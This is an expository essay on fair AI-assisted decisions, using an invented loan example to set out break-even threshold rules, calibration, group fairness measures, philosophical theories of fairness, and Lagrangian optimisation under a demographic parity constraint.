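# Fair Decisions with AI Assistance: When and How to Depart from Maximising Average Utility

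## The decision rule that maximises average utility

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model predicts something about a case and a person decides what to do. For example, a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and a loan officer grants or refuses the loan. Judges deciding on bail, doctors choosing treatments and recruiters sifting applications work with similar tools. Researchers usually assume that the decision maker seeks the highest *average utility*, which is the benefit minus the loss to the decision maker from each decision, averaged over all cases. That aim leads to a simple rule, which leaves out any claim to fair treatment that the applicants, defendants or patients may have. A decision maker who wants to honour such a claim may need another rule that lowers average utility. The simple rule is still the place to start, because anyone who departs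 from it has to explain what they are giving up and why.

### One decision, two outcomes, four utilities

The basic model has a yes-or-no decision and an outcome that is not yet known. D = 1 means accepting a case and D = 0 means rejecting it, while Y = 1 is the good outcome (the borrower repays) and Y = 0 is the bad one. Each combination has a utility, u(D, Y), so four numbers describe everything the decision maker cares about.

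*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) adds to this setting an AI that only advises and a human who makes every decision. The AI reports a probability that Y = 1, called the *AI confidence*. The human has already estimated the same probability, perhaps using information that the AI lacks, and this estimate is called the *human confidence*. A *decision policy* is a rule that gives, for each kind of case, the decision or the probability of each decision. Combining the two estimates is a separate problem, but the basic rule needs only one probability, p, whatever its source.

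Not every set of four numbers makes sense. Accepting should beat rejecting when the outcome is good, and rejecting should beat accepting when it is bad:

u(1,1) > u(0,1) and u(0,0) > u(1,0)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, calls the equivalent conditions on costs "reasonableness" conditions. If exactly one of them fails, the best policy is to accept everybody or reject everybody, so the prediction is useless.

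Suppose a lender earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 3 when a borrower defaults, so u(1,1) = 1 and u(1,0) = −3. Refusing an application yields 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid, since no money changes hands. Elkan found an error on this point in the costs published with a well-known German credit dataset. Those costs are 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for the other two cases. If the bank has one customer in each of the four cases, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4, so the two scenarios differ by 8. But the published costs total 6 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, a difference of only 6.

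The error happens not to affect which loans the bank should make, but it distorts the totals, so it would also distort any claim that a fairness requirement costs the lender a given percentage of its profit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the good outcome has probability p. The expected utility of accepting is

p × u(1,1) + (1 − p) × u(1,0)

and that of rejecting is

p × u(0,1) + (1 − p) × u(0,0).

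Subtract the second from the first. What remains is p times the gain from accepting a good case, u(1,1) − u(0,1), minus (1 − p) times the loss from accepting a bad one, u(0,0) − u(1,0). Accepting is worthwhile when this difference is positive, and the two options tie at

break-even probability = loss ÷ (gain + loss).

The lender gains 1 if a borrower repays and loses 3 if they don't. A loan to someone who repays with probability p is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. This is zero at the *break-even probability*, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

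The break-even point depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a lender who would earn 100 or lose 300 has the same break-even point. Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain uses the same formula. In that model, as restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 1 and H = 3, the threshold is again 0.75.

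The break-even point is 0.5 only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In that case, maximising utility means maximising the number of correct guesses. Otherwise, deciding by the most likely outcome can lead to the wrong decision. For example, a loan applicant with a 70% chance of repaying will probably repay, but the lender should still refuse the loan if the break-even point is above 0.7.

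Applying this test to each person in turn gives the best average over everyone. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof for bail decisions, which carries over to loans. If a policy accepts an applicant with probability d, that applicant adds d × (4p − 3) to the expected total. The total is a sum of such terms, and no applicant's term depends on anyone else's, so the lender can maximise each separately by setting d to 1 where 4p − 3 is positive and to 0 where it is negative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) derives the same result for any number of possible actions. Choosing between two actions at random never helps, because the expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed the better one. The best policy is therefore a *threshold rule*, which accepts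 everyone whose p reaches a set value, here 0.75 for all applicants.

That conclusion assumes that the stakes are the same in every case. If large loans lose proportionally more on default than small ones, the break-even point varies with loan size, which is why Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) write the threshold as a function of the applicant's features in *First-See-Then-Design*. The conclusion also assumes that the lender has enough money. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that under a resource constraint the decision maker can no longer consider each case in isolation.

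### Two hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans of the same size. The groups might differ by race or sex. The applicants fall into four bands by their true probability of repaying.

| Probability of repaying | Expected value of one loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.6 | 40 | 20 | accept |
| 0.85 | +0.4 | 30 | 20 | accept |
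| 0.7 | −0.2 | 20 | 30 | reject |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 10 | 30 | reject |

The rule that maximises average utility accepts 70 people from A and 40 from B. Group A's loans bring in 40 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 36, and group B's bring in 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 20. The total is 56, or 0.28 per applicant. Of the 110 borrowers, the lender should expect 96.5 to repay and 13.5 to default, which gives the same 56.

Moving the threshold in either direction costs the lender money. If it also accepts the 50 people at 0.7 because each will probably repay, the total falls to 46. If it requires at least 0.9, the total falls to 36.

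A lender who served only group B would also set the threshold at 0.75, because the break-even point depends only on the utilities, not on who is applying. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) uses the term "single-threshold fairness" for the view that this rule is already fair, because it holds everyone to the same standard and that standard is the best one for each subgroup taken alone.

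### What the AI's probability has to mean

The lender in the example knows each applicant's true probability of repaying. Real lenders have a model's estimate, and the threshold rule is only as good as that estimate. The property that makes it safe to act on is *calibration*. Among all the cases to which the AI gives probability v, a share v should turn out to have the outcome. In symbols, with b for the AI confidence,

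P(Y = 1 | b = v) = v for every value v that the AI reports.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that a decision maker who has only a calibrated prediction can do no better than treat it as the true probability. The lender therefore need only compare b with 0.75. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if trusting the predictions is the best response in every possible decision problem, the predictions must be calibrated. The first result covers rules that use only the prediction, so a loan officer with extra knowledge may do better.

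Simeone, like Gopalan and Hu, warns that a predictor can be calibrated but uninformative. Across both groups, 151.5 of the 200 applicants are expected to repay, or 75.75%, so an AI that reported 0.7575 for everyone would be perfectly calibrated. Because that number is just above break-even, the lender would accept everyone and make 6 instead of 56. An AI that reported each group's average, 0.805 for A and 0.71 for B, would be calibrated even within each group. The lender would then accept all of A and none of B, and make 22. The 40 good prospects in B would be rejected because the AI gave them the same score as the rest of their group. Gopalan and Hu add that a predictor calibrated over a whole population can be badly wrong about a small part of it, such as patients with an unusual medical history.

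When stakes differ between cases, overall calibration is not enough. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), expected-utility calculations give the right cumulative total if the predictions are calibrated within each set of cases that share the same utilities. A model that overestimates repayment on large loans and underestimates it on small ones could pass a check of overall calibration and still cost the lender a lot of money.

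No real model is perfectly calibrated. If this one reported 0.8 for the people who repay at a rate of 0.7, the lender would accept all 50 of them and lose 10. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) covers how to choose a threshold when the decision maker knows only a bound on the miscalibration. Overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of damage, so the best threshold may differ from the one for a perfect predictor.

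The fairness literature also uses "calibration" in a looser sense. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mean by it that a given score goes with the same outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | s, G) = P(Y = 1 | s)

where s is the score and G the group. This makes a score comparable across groups without making it a probability. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an extreme case: subtract every true risk from 1, and the resulting score is calibrated in this sense while ranking everybody backwards. Here the word always has the first, stricter meaning, and the probabilities in the lending example satisfy both.

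### Three ways to compare the groups

The lender has applied the same standard to everyone, using accurate probabilities, and has accepted 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Whether that is unfair depends partly on which people we compare.

*Demographic parity*, which some papers call statistical parity, compares all applicants. It requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

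*Equal opportunity* looks only at the people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it with loans as an example, and it requires that such people have the same chance of getting one in either group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Predictive equality* looks at the people who would not repay. It requires equal false positive rates, a false positive being a case that the decision maker accepts and that turns out badly:

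P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues use the name equalized odds for a policy that satisfies the second and third conditions together.

The best rule for the lender fails all three tests. In group A, 61.5 of the 80.5 people expected to repay get loans, compared with 35 of 71 in group B. Among those expected to default, 8.5 of 19.5 get loans in group A, compared with 5 of 29 in group B.

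| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, all applicants | 70% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate, those who would repay | 76.4% | 49.3% |
| Acceptance rate, those who would default | 43.6% | 17.2% |

A lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly the people who repay, about 80 in A and 71 in B. These decisions would satisfy equal opportunity and predictive equality but violate demographic parity.

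Predictive equality compares false positive rates between groups, but a false positive means something different in bail than in lending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the measure for bail, where D = 1 means detaining a defendant and Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. A false positive is then a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime, so a gap between races in that rate understandably causes anger. In lending, a false positive is a borrower who defaults. The lending measure closest in spirit to predictive equality in bail is equal opportunity, which compares how often applicants who would have repaid are refused a loan.

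The last two rows of the table would also be harder to fill in for a real bank. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) note in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that a lender finds out whether a customer defaults only if it grants the loan. The probabilities are known for the invented applicants, but a real bank would have to estimate those probabilities for everyone it refused.

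### What the standard model leaves out

The lender's total of 56 reflects none of these gaps. The utility u(D, Y) depends only on the decision and the outcome, so the total would be the same if all 110 loans had gone to one group with the same outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez build their theory of AI-assisted decisions on this kind of utility. Near the end of the 2023 paper, they list the assumption that decision makers want to maximise average utility as a limitation, and they note in one sentence that the decision maker may have "fairness desiderata" where decisions are "consequential to individuals". The 2026 follow-up still defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected utility.

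The argument for a single threshold worked because each applicant's contribution to average utility was independent of everyone else's. A fairness requirement links decisions about different applicants, so adding one takes more than adjusting a number in the model. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), which labels the unconstrained policy "MaxUtil", observes that under a fairness constraint the acceptance rate in one group determines which rates are allowed in the other. A lender committed to equal acceptance rates can't decide on a group B applicant at 0.7 by looking at that applicant alone, because the decision also depends on how many people in group A are getting loans.

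## Choosing what fairness requires

The lender would lose an average of 0.2 on each loan to the 30 applicants in group B who have a 70% chance of repaying, so it needs a reason that outweighs this loss to accept them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several reasons, based on different views of what the lender owes an applicant. Acting on some of them would not make an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying any more likely to get a loan.

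### Averages and fair chances

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that what is good overall must be a sum of what is good for each person. For a fixed number of people, the largest sum is also the highest average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rebuild the argument from two premises. The first is that expected utility theory holds for moral judgements as well as individual ones, so the value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. The second, *ex-ante Pareto*, is that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone.

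Comparing two gambles shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob both want a loan. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both of them get loans or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the only loan. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the gambles are equally good. With W for overall value,

½ W(both) + ½ W(neither) = ½ W(Ann only) + ½ W(Bob only)

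If W(neither) is 0, then W(both) = W(Ann only) + W(Bob only). The two loans together are worth the sum of their separate values, with no bonus for spreading them evenly.

Harsanyi's sum covers everyone a decision affects, but the total of 56 in the lending example covers only the lender, so his argument doesn't support the lender's rule as it stands. A lender who followed Harsanyi would accept any applicant at 0.7 who stood to gain more than 0.2 on a common scale of well-being, which could include all 20 applicants at 0.7 in group A. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the theorem adds up utility numbers that may not measure well-being.

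Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that Harsanyi had left out fair chances. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and two identical people want it. The government can give the good to one of them, Ann, or toss a coin. One person gets the good either way, so the expected utility axioms imply that the two policies are equally good. Many people still think the coin toss is better. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long.

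Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, work out what a planner who agrees with Diamond should maximise. For two people who count equally, one function that fits their axioms is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the good is worth 1, giving it to Ann outright yields W = λ. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected utility of ½ and yields W = (1 + λ)/2, which is larger. At λ = 1 the function becomes the square of the sum, which ranks policies exactly as Harsanyi's sum does, and the coin no longer helps.

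One objection to Diamond is that the coin tossing would never stop. If tossing a coin is better than giving the good to Ann, then after Ann wins, the same reasoning seems to call for another toss. Epstein and Segal reply that Bob has had his chance, so he and Ann no longer have equal claims. Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". They answer that their axiom favours a lottery only where society is indifferent between the possible outcomes, and that society may have no reason to be indifferent after a natural lottery has taken place.

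Broome responds by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. A patient who loses a fair draw is in a different position from one the doctor simply passed over, so a preference for the draw no longer conflicts with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that somebody still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether it can be done without contradiction.

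Diamond's argument gives the applicant at 0.7 little help, because it applies when two outcomes are equally good, and the lender doesn't regard a loan at 0.7 as equal to one at 0.85. It matters if the lender decides to make a limited number of loans at 0.7, since all 50 applicants at that level, 20 in A and 30 in B, then look the same to the lender. A draw among them is fairer than taking whoever applied first, and it keeps a loan officer from favouring friends. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman who had helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression".

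### Claims and their strength

In Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying people's *claims* in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when somebody owes it to her, and not merely when there is some other reason to give it to her, such as the benefit to third parties. When the good is indivisible, Broome proposes a weighted lottery in which each person's relative chance matches the relative strength of their claim (Sharadin 2016, *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*).

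It isn't obvious that a loan applicant has a claim, or what would make it strong. The applicant's probability of repaying, p, matters to the lender because it affects profit, but the lender doesn't owe the applicant a profitable loan. If need creates claims, a poor applicant with p = 0.7 may have a stronger one than a rich applicant with p = 0.9. But suppose the lender has promised to treat people according to their creditworthiness, so that the strength of a claim is p. An applicant at 0.7 should then have 7/9 of the chance of getting a loan that an applicant at 0.9 has. If everyone at 0.9 gets a loan, people at 0.7 get one with probability 78% and people at 0.5 with probability 56%.

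That lottery would cut the lender's total from 56 to about 25. It would still accept more of group A (89%) than of group B (79%), in the same ratio as the groups' average probabilities of repaying (80.5% and 71%). Broome's theory therefore does not support demographic parity here, unless the two groups' claims are equally strong on average.

Critics have objected to both the lottery and the emphasis on proportion. Sharadin discusses James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood's objection that weighted lotteries for indivisible goods are unacceptable. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that a lottery can contribute to fairness, but holds that this should count only after the decision maker has achieved as much fairness as possible in what people actually receive. Loans, unlike kidneys, come in different sizes, so a lender persuaded by Lazenby might consider smaller loans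 for people at 0.7 before drawing lots for full-sized ones.

Broome's theory is also purely comparative. In a passage Christian Piller discusses in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome writes that people with equal claims get perfect fairness when they all receive the same amount, even if it is very little "or indeed none at all". A lender could meet that standard by lending to no one. *Fairness Between Competing Claims* criticises this part of the theory on the ground that fairness can't depend only on how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another.

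Broome can still condemn the closed bank, because he doesn't think fairness alone settles what to do. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

### The worse off and the worst off

Some moral theories are based on how badly off people are, whatever claims they have. Derek Parfit set out one of these, the *priority view*, in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Its supporters, called prioritarians, don't object to inequality in itself, and would give a poor person the same extra weight if nobody richer existed.

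Suppose a loan would bring the applicant at 0.7 an expected gain of 0.15 and the lender a loss of 0.2. The sum is negative, so a lender following Harsanyi's rule would refuse her. If she is so badly off that a prioritarian lender counts her gains double, her weighted gain of 0.3 exceeds the lender's loss, and she should get the loan. The extra weight depends only on how badly off she is, so the prioritarian lender would treat an equally poor applicant from group A the same way and give no extra weight to a well-off applicant from group B.

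Giving extra weight to the badly off can also count against a loan. Suppose the applicant's well-being is 4 now, and would rise to 6 if she borrowed and repaid but fall to 0 if she defaulted. With a 0.7 chance of repayment, her expected well-being with the loan is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the loan is a good prospect for her. But a prioritarian who values each outcome at the square root of her well-being would score the loan at 0.7 × √6, or 1.71, and her present position at √4 = 2. That prioritarian would refuse her the loan for her own sake, even if the lender lost nothing. A prioritarian who instead applied the square root to her expected well-being would lend, since √4.2 exceeds √4. Valuing outcomes one at a time means giving up ex-ante Pareto, one of Harsanyi's premises, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers who reject it.

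In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would occupy in it. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anybody and so prefers the highest average utility. Rawls denied that the chooser has grounds for assigning those chances. He argued for the *difference principle*, under which social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

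Rawls meant his principle for the *basic structure* of society, its main political and economic institutions, and judged it by people's prospects over a whole life. He did not mean it as a test for single transactions, so a rule that the lender should choose the policy that is best for the worse-off group of applicants may be defensible, but it isn't Rawls's. A Rawlsian can ask whether the credit system, together with taxes and welfare payments, does as much as possible for the least advantaged, some of whom never apply for loans. The answer might leave the 0.75 threshold unchanged, and it would not directly determine how the lender should treat the applicant at 0.7.

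Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity differs from the condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Rawls wanted people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them to have similar prospects, whatever class they were born into. Hardt and colleagues' condition compares people who would repay a loan, and whether someone would repay depends partly on the wealth they started with.

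### Redress between groups, and levelling down

The applicant's membership of group B has made no difference so far, but it matters to those who want equality between social groups as a remedy for injustice. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish the complaints that individuals may have about a decision from the reasons to object to differences between groups.

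Suppose that lenders refused members of group B for decades because of their race. Families in B would have shorter credit histories and less wealth to fall back on, so they would default more often. A repayment probability of 0.7 could then be accurate and still reflect that treatment. A lender that refuses everyone at 0.7 adds to the disadvantage, although it applies the same rule to both groups. On this view, the lender has a reason to accept the 30 people at 0.7 in group B that it doesn't have for the 20 at 0.7 in group A. Accepting them would raise B's acceptance rate from 40% to 70%, the same as A's, and would cost the lender 6.

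The argument is weaker if the gap between the groups has causes unconnected with injustice, and it does not explain why this particular lender should pay. Acting on it may also help the wrong people, because those whom the injustice hurt most could be among the 30 at 0.5 or among those who never applied.

The lender could also equalise acceptance rates in a much worse way, by keeping its policy for group B and refusing the 30 people at 0.85 in group A, so that each group had a rate of 40%. The lender would lose 12, thirty good applicants would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain anything. This is called *levelling down*, and Parfit used such cases to argue against people who think inequality is bad in itself. They seem committed to saying that the change is an improvement in one respect, although it benefits nobody. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they value only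 benefits to people.

Many egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect but deny that it is better overall, because they also care about how well people fare. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, rejects the levelling-down objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Broome holds that unfairness is itself a harm to the person who suffers it, in which case removing it benefits someone. Someone who objects to inequality only because of how it arose can reply that refusing good applicants from A does nothing to put that right.

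The last reply seems the most useful to a lender that wants to remedy past exclusion. Equal rates of 70% and equal rates of 40% both satisfy demographic parity, but only the higher rate helps group B. The formula alone doesn't express that aim, so the lender also has to rule out reaching equality by making group A worse off.

### One threshold for everyone

Supporters of single-threshold fairness think the lender was already treating the groups equally. If it accepted the applicant at 0.7 but still turned away the 20 people at 0.7 in group A, those 20 could complain that the lender had refused them because of their group.

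*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2021) connects this position with the economist Gary Becker's account of taste-based discrimination, in which a decision maker acts as if dealing with one group carried an extra cost. Under a single threshold, the lender demands the same expected return from every borrower. With thresholds of 0.7 for B and 0.75 for A, it accepts a loss on some borrowers in B that it wouldn't accept on anyone in A.

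Supporters of this view look at *marginal* cases, the people who only just get a loan. In both groups, these are the applicants at the 0.85 threshold. Acceptance rates differ because a larger share of one group is above the threshold, and supporters don't think this shows anything about how the lender treats either group.

The argument is strong if the threshold is justified, but the figure of 0.75 leaves out the applicant's gains and losses. If a refusal does more harm to people in B, perhaps because other lenders also turn them away, then a threshold that took this into account would differ between the groups. Deborah Hellman, whose work Loi and Heitz discuss, is concerned with related cases, in which the relative importance of the two kinds of mistake, such as punishing an innocent person and letting a guilty one go, depends on the person's group.

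### Hedden's coins

The lender's choice is harder because it can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. This follows from a set of theorems that researchers proved while arguing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders correctly replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out the theorems, one of which concerns scores that are calibrated within each group. If the groups have different rates of the outcome and the predictions are imperfect, the groups' average scores must differ among people who have the outcome, among people who don't, or both. Both conditions hold in the lending example.

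Hedden responds by asking which measures are really requirements of fairness. He collects eleven and tests them with an invented case. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm reports the number on the label as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet the results differ between the rooms, even though half the people in each room get heads.

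| Measure | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions among people who get heads | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions among people who get tails | 30% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |
| All wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

If heads stands for the good outcome, the algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. It violates ten of the eleven measures, all except calibration within each group, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden infers that none of those ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may be evidence that something is wrong.

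Hedden admits that race affects people's lives in ways that his rooms don't, but this doesn't answer his argument, because a single fair case that fails a test is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require passing it. A more promising reply comes from *People are not coins* (Viganò, Heitz and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes predictions based on data about the individual from those based on data about similar people. Hedden's labels describe each person's own coin, while most algorithms judge a person by the record of others. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, so a measure that fairness doesn't require for coins may still be required for people.

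Hedden extends his case to loans and reoffending, but there too he assumes that each score equals the individual's own probability. The invented loan applicants are given true probabilities, so they resemble Hedden's coins more closely than a real bank's customers do. A real lender that sees a score of 0.7 knows how often people with similar records repaid, and that comparison may suit some applicants better than others.

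Whether fairness requires calibration is also disputed. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring. Every applicant also belongs to many groups. A score that is calibrated for groups A and B may be badly off for women in B or young people in A, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group to which a person belongs. Calibration can even require using group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each with an unlabelled coin. Every coin has a 0.1 chance of heads in one room and 0.3 in the other, so predictions can be calibrated within each room only by taking account of which room each person is in. If forced to choose, he would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration.

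Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions. He allows that a fair algorithm can contribute to unfair decisions, and that the best remedy may be to change the background conditions, for example through reparations or taxes, or to use different thresholds for different groups. The lender could therefore accept everything he says about coins and still lend to the 30 people at 0.7 in group B.

### When an uneven score wrongs someone

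Loi and Heitz test *between-group calibration*, their name for the looser sense of calibration, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, using a definition from Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, wrongful discrimination occurs when someone treats a person worse for belonging to a socially important group, and either such acts make the group's members worse off relative to others or the motive is hostility or a belief that they are inferior. They argue that, under this definition, violating between-group calibration is discrimination in some settings and harmless in others.

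In the first case in "Fair Decisions with AI Assistance", Ann and Bob use a film recommender that reports the chance that they will enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0, so each should watch whenever the chance exceeds 0.5. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. Bob doesn't know that his scores are wrong. If they were all 0.2 too high, he would watch every film with a true chance above 0.3 and gain only 0.21 on average. If the system gives men in general wrong scores like Bob's, it discriminates against them. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this, because the mistakes can differ in size. Bob loses 0.8 on average when he watches a film he has a 10% chance of liking, while Ann loses 0.2 on average when she watches one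 she has a 40% chance of liking.

The other case is a judge deciding on parole for men and women who reoffend at different rates. The judge sets a separate risk threshold for each sex so that the error rates match, which means that "high risk" and "low risk" can't mean the same for men and women. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance of being kept in prison, so they conclude that neither group is worse off and that the judge doesn't discriminate.

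A lender that reasoned like this judge would try to wrongly refuse the same share of people who would have repaid in each group, which is equal opportunity. To match group A's acceptance rate of 76.4% among such people, it would have to accept 27 or 28 of the 30 people at 0.7 in group B.

But the conclusion depends on whom one averages over. Equal opportunity at that rate leaves about 19 people wrongly refused among the 100 applicants in A and about 17 among the 100 in B, because more people in A would have repaid. The average harm among all applicants therefore differs between the groups. The same problem arises with Loi and Heitz's judge, and their claim that no group is worse off holds only among people who would not reoffend.

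Ann and Bob use the scores to decide for themselves, while the judge decides about other people. The same distinction applies to lending. If a bank shows applicants their own scores to help them decide whether to borrow, an uneven score harms them directly, as it harms Bob. If only the loan officer sees the score, what happens to applicants depends on the officer's decisions, which the officer can adjust by other means.

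### Whose utility, owed to whom, at what price

Much of the disagreement comes from three questions that are easy to confuse, one of which is whose utility counts. The lender's total includes only its own gains and losses, while Harsanyi and Parfit include everyone's. Loi and Heitz count only the people subject to the decisions when they ask whether a judge discriminates. A decision maker can therefore depart from maximising its own utility without caring about equality, by considering how a refusal affects the applicant.

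The lender also has to decide whether it owes fairness to individuals or to groups. Hedden doubts that anyone owes it to groups, and asks only whether an individual suffers unfairness because of belonging to one. If the lender accepts all 30 people at 0.7 in B and none of the 20 at 0.7 in A, comparing the groups shows 70% for both, but individuals with the same probability get different answers. Someone who favours the policy has to explain to the 20 why redress for group B justifies refusing them.

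Finally, a lender may treat fairness as an absolute constraint or as one value among others. Equal acceptance rates led to a loss of 6 in the example. If the 30 people had been at 0.5 instead of 0.7, accepting them would have led to a loss of 30. A lender with an absolute constraint accepts either loss, while one that weighs fairness against other goods, as Broome does, might accept a loss of 6 but not 30. Weighing seems to fit most of these views better. For example, redress for past exclusion is a reason to help group B, and such reasons usually have limits.

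| View | Applicant in group B at 0.7 | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own average utility | Refuse | One threshold at the lender's break-even probability |
| Everyone's average utility (Harsanyi) | Accept if her gain exceeds the lender's loss of 0.2 | Highest sum of utilities, including the applicants' |
| Fair chances (Diamond) | Same chance as anyone whose case is equally good | Equal acceptance probabilities in tied cases |
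| Claims (Broome) | A chance that matches the strength of her claim | Acceptance probability proportional to claim strength |
| Priority to the worse off (Parfit) | Depends on how badly off she is and what she stands to gain or lose | Highest sum of well-being, with extra weight at low levels |
| The difference principle (Rawls) | No direct answer | A condition on institutions, not on single decisions |
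| Redress between groups | Accept, ahead of group A at 0.7 | Demographic parity, without levelling down |
| Equal harm from mistakes (the judge in Loi and Heitz) | Accept 27 or 28 of the 30 | Equal opportunity |
| One standard for everyone | Refuse, as in group A | One threshold, with probabilities calibrated within each group |

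## Finding the best rule under a group fairness constraint

A lender who has chosen a fairness condition still has to choose a policy, because many policies satisfy the same condition. Demographic parity holds whether the lender accepts 10% of each group or 70%, regardless of which applicants make up that share. The natural choice is the policy that gives up the least average utility. Finding it is harder than finding the best policy without the constraint, because the decision about each applicant now depends on the decisions about the others. The standard tool is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which replaces the constraint with a weighted term in the objective, so the lender can again consider each applicant separately.

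### A price on the gap

Let c be the break-even probability, which is 0.75 in the example. A loan to someone who repays with probability p is worth 4p − 3, which equals 4(p − c). The factor of 4 doesn't affect which policy is best, so the lender can drop it and maximise the sum of d × (p − c) over all applicants, where d is the probability of accepting that applicant.

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero:

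gap = (number accepted in A) ÷ N(A) − (number accepted in B) ÷ N(B)

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of applicants. Now suppose the lender had to pay λ for each unit of the gap. It would maximise

sum of d × (p − c) − λ × gap

Accepting one more person in A widens the gap by 1/N(A), which costs λ/N(A). Accepting one more person in B narrows it and earns λ/N(B). The whole expression is then a sum with one term per applicant:

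in A: d × (p − c − λ/N(A))

in B: d × (p − c + λ/N(B))

As in the unconstrained problem, the lender should set d to 1 where the bracket is positive and to 0 where it is negative. The threshold is c + λ/N(A) for group A and c − λ/N(B) for group B. Each threshold is c minus a group-specific constant, which is negative for A.

The remaining step is to find a penalty rate at which the lender's chosen policy has no gap. That policy has the highest utility of all policies without a gap. Any other policy without a gap would also incur no penalty, so the lender would have chosen it if its utility were higher.

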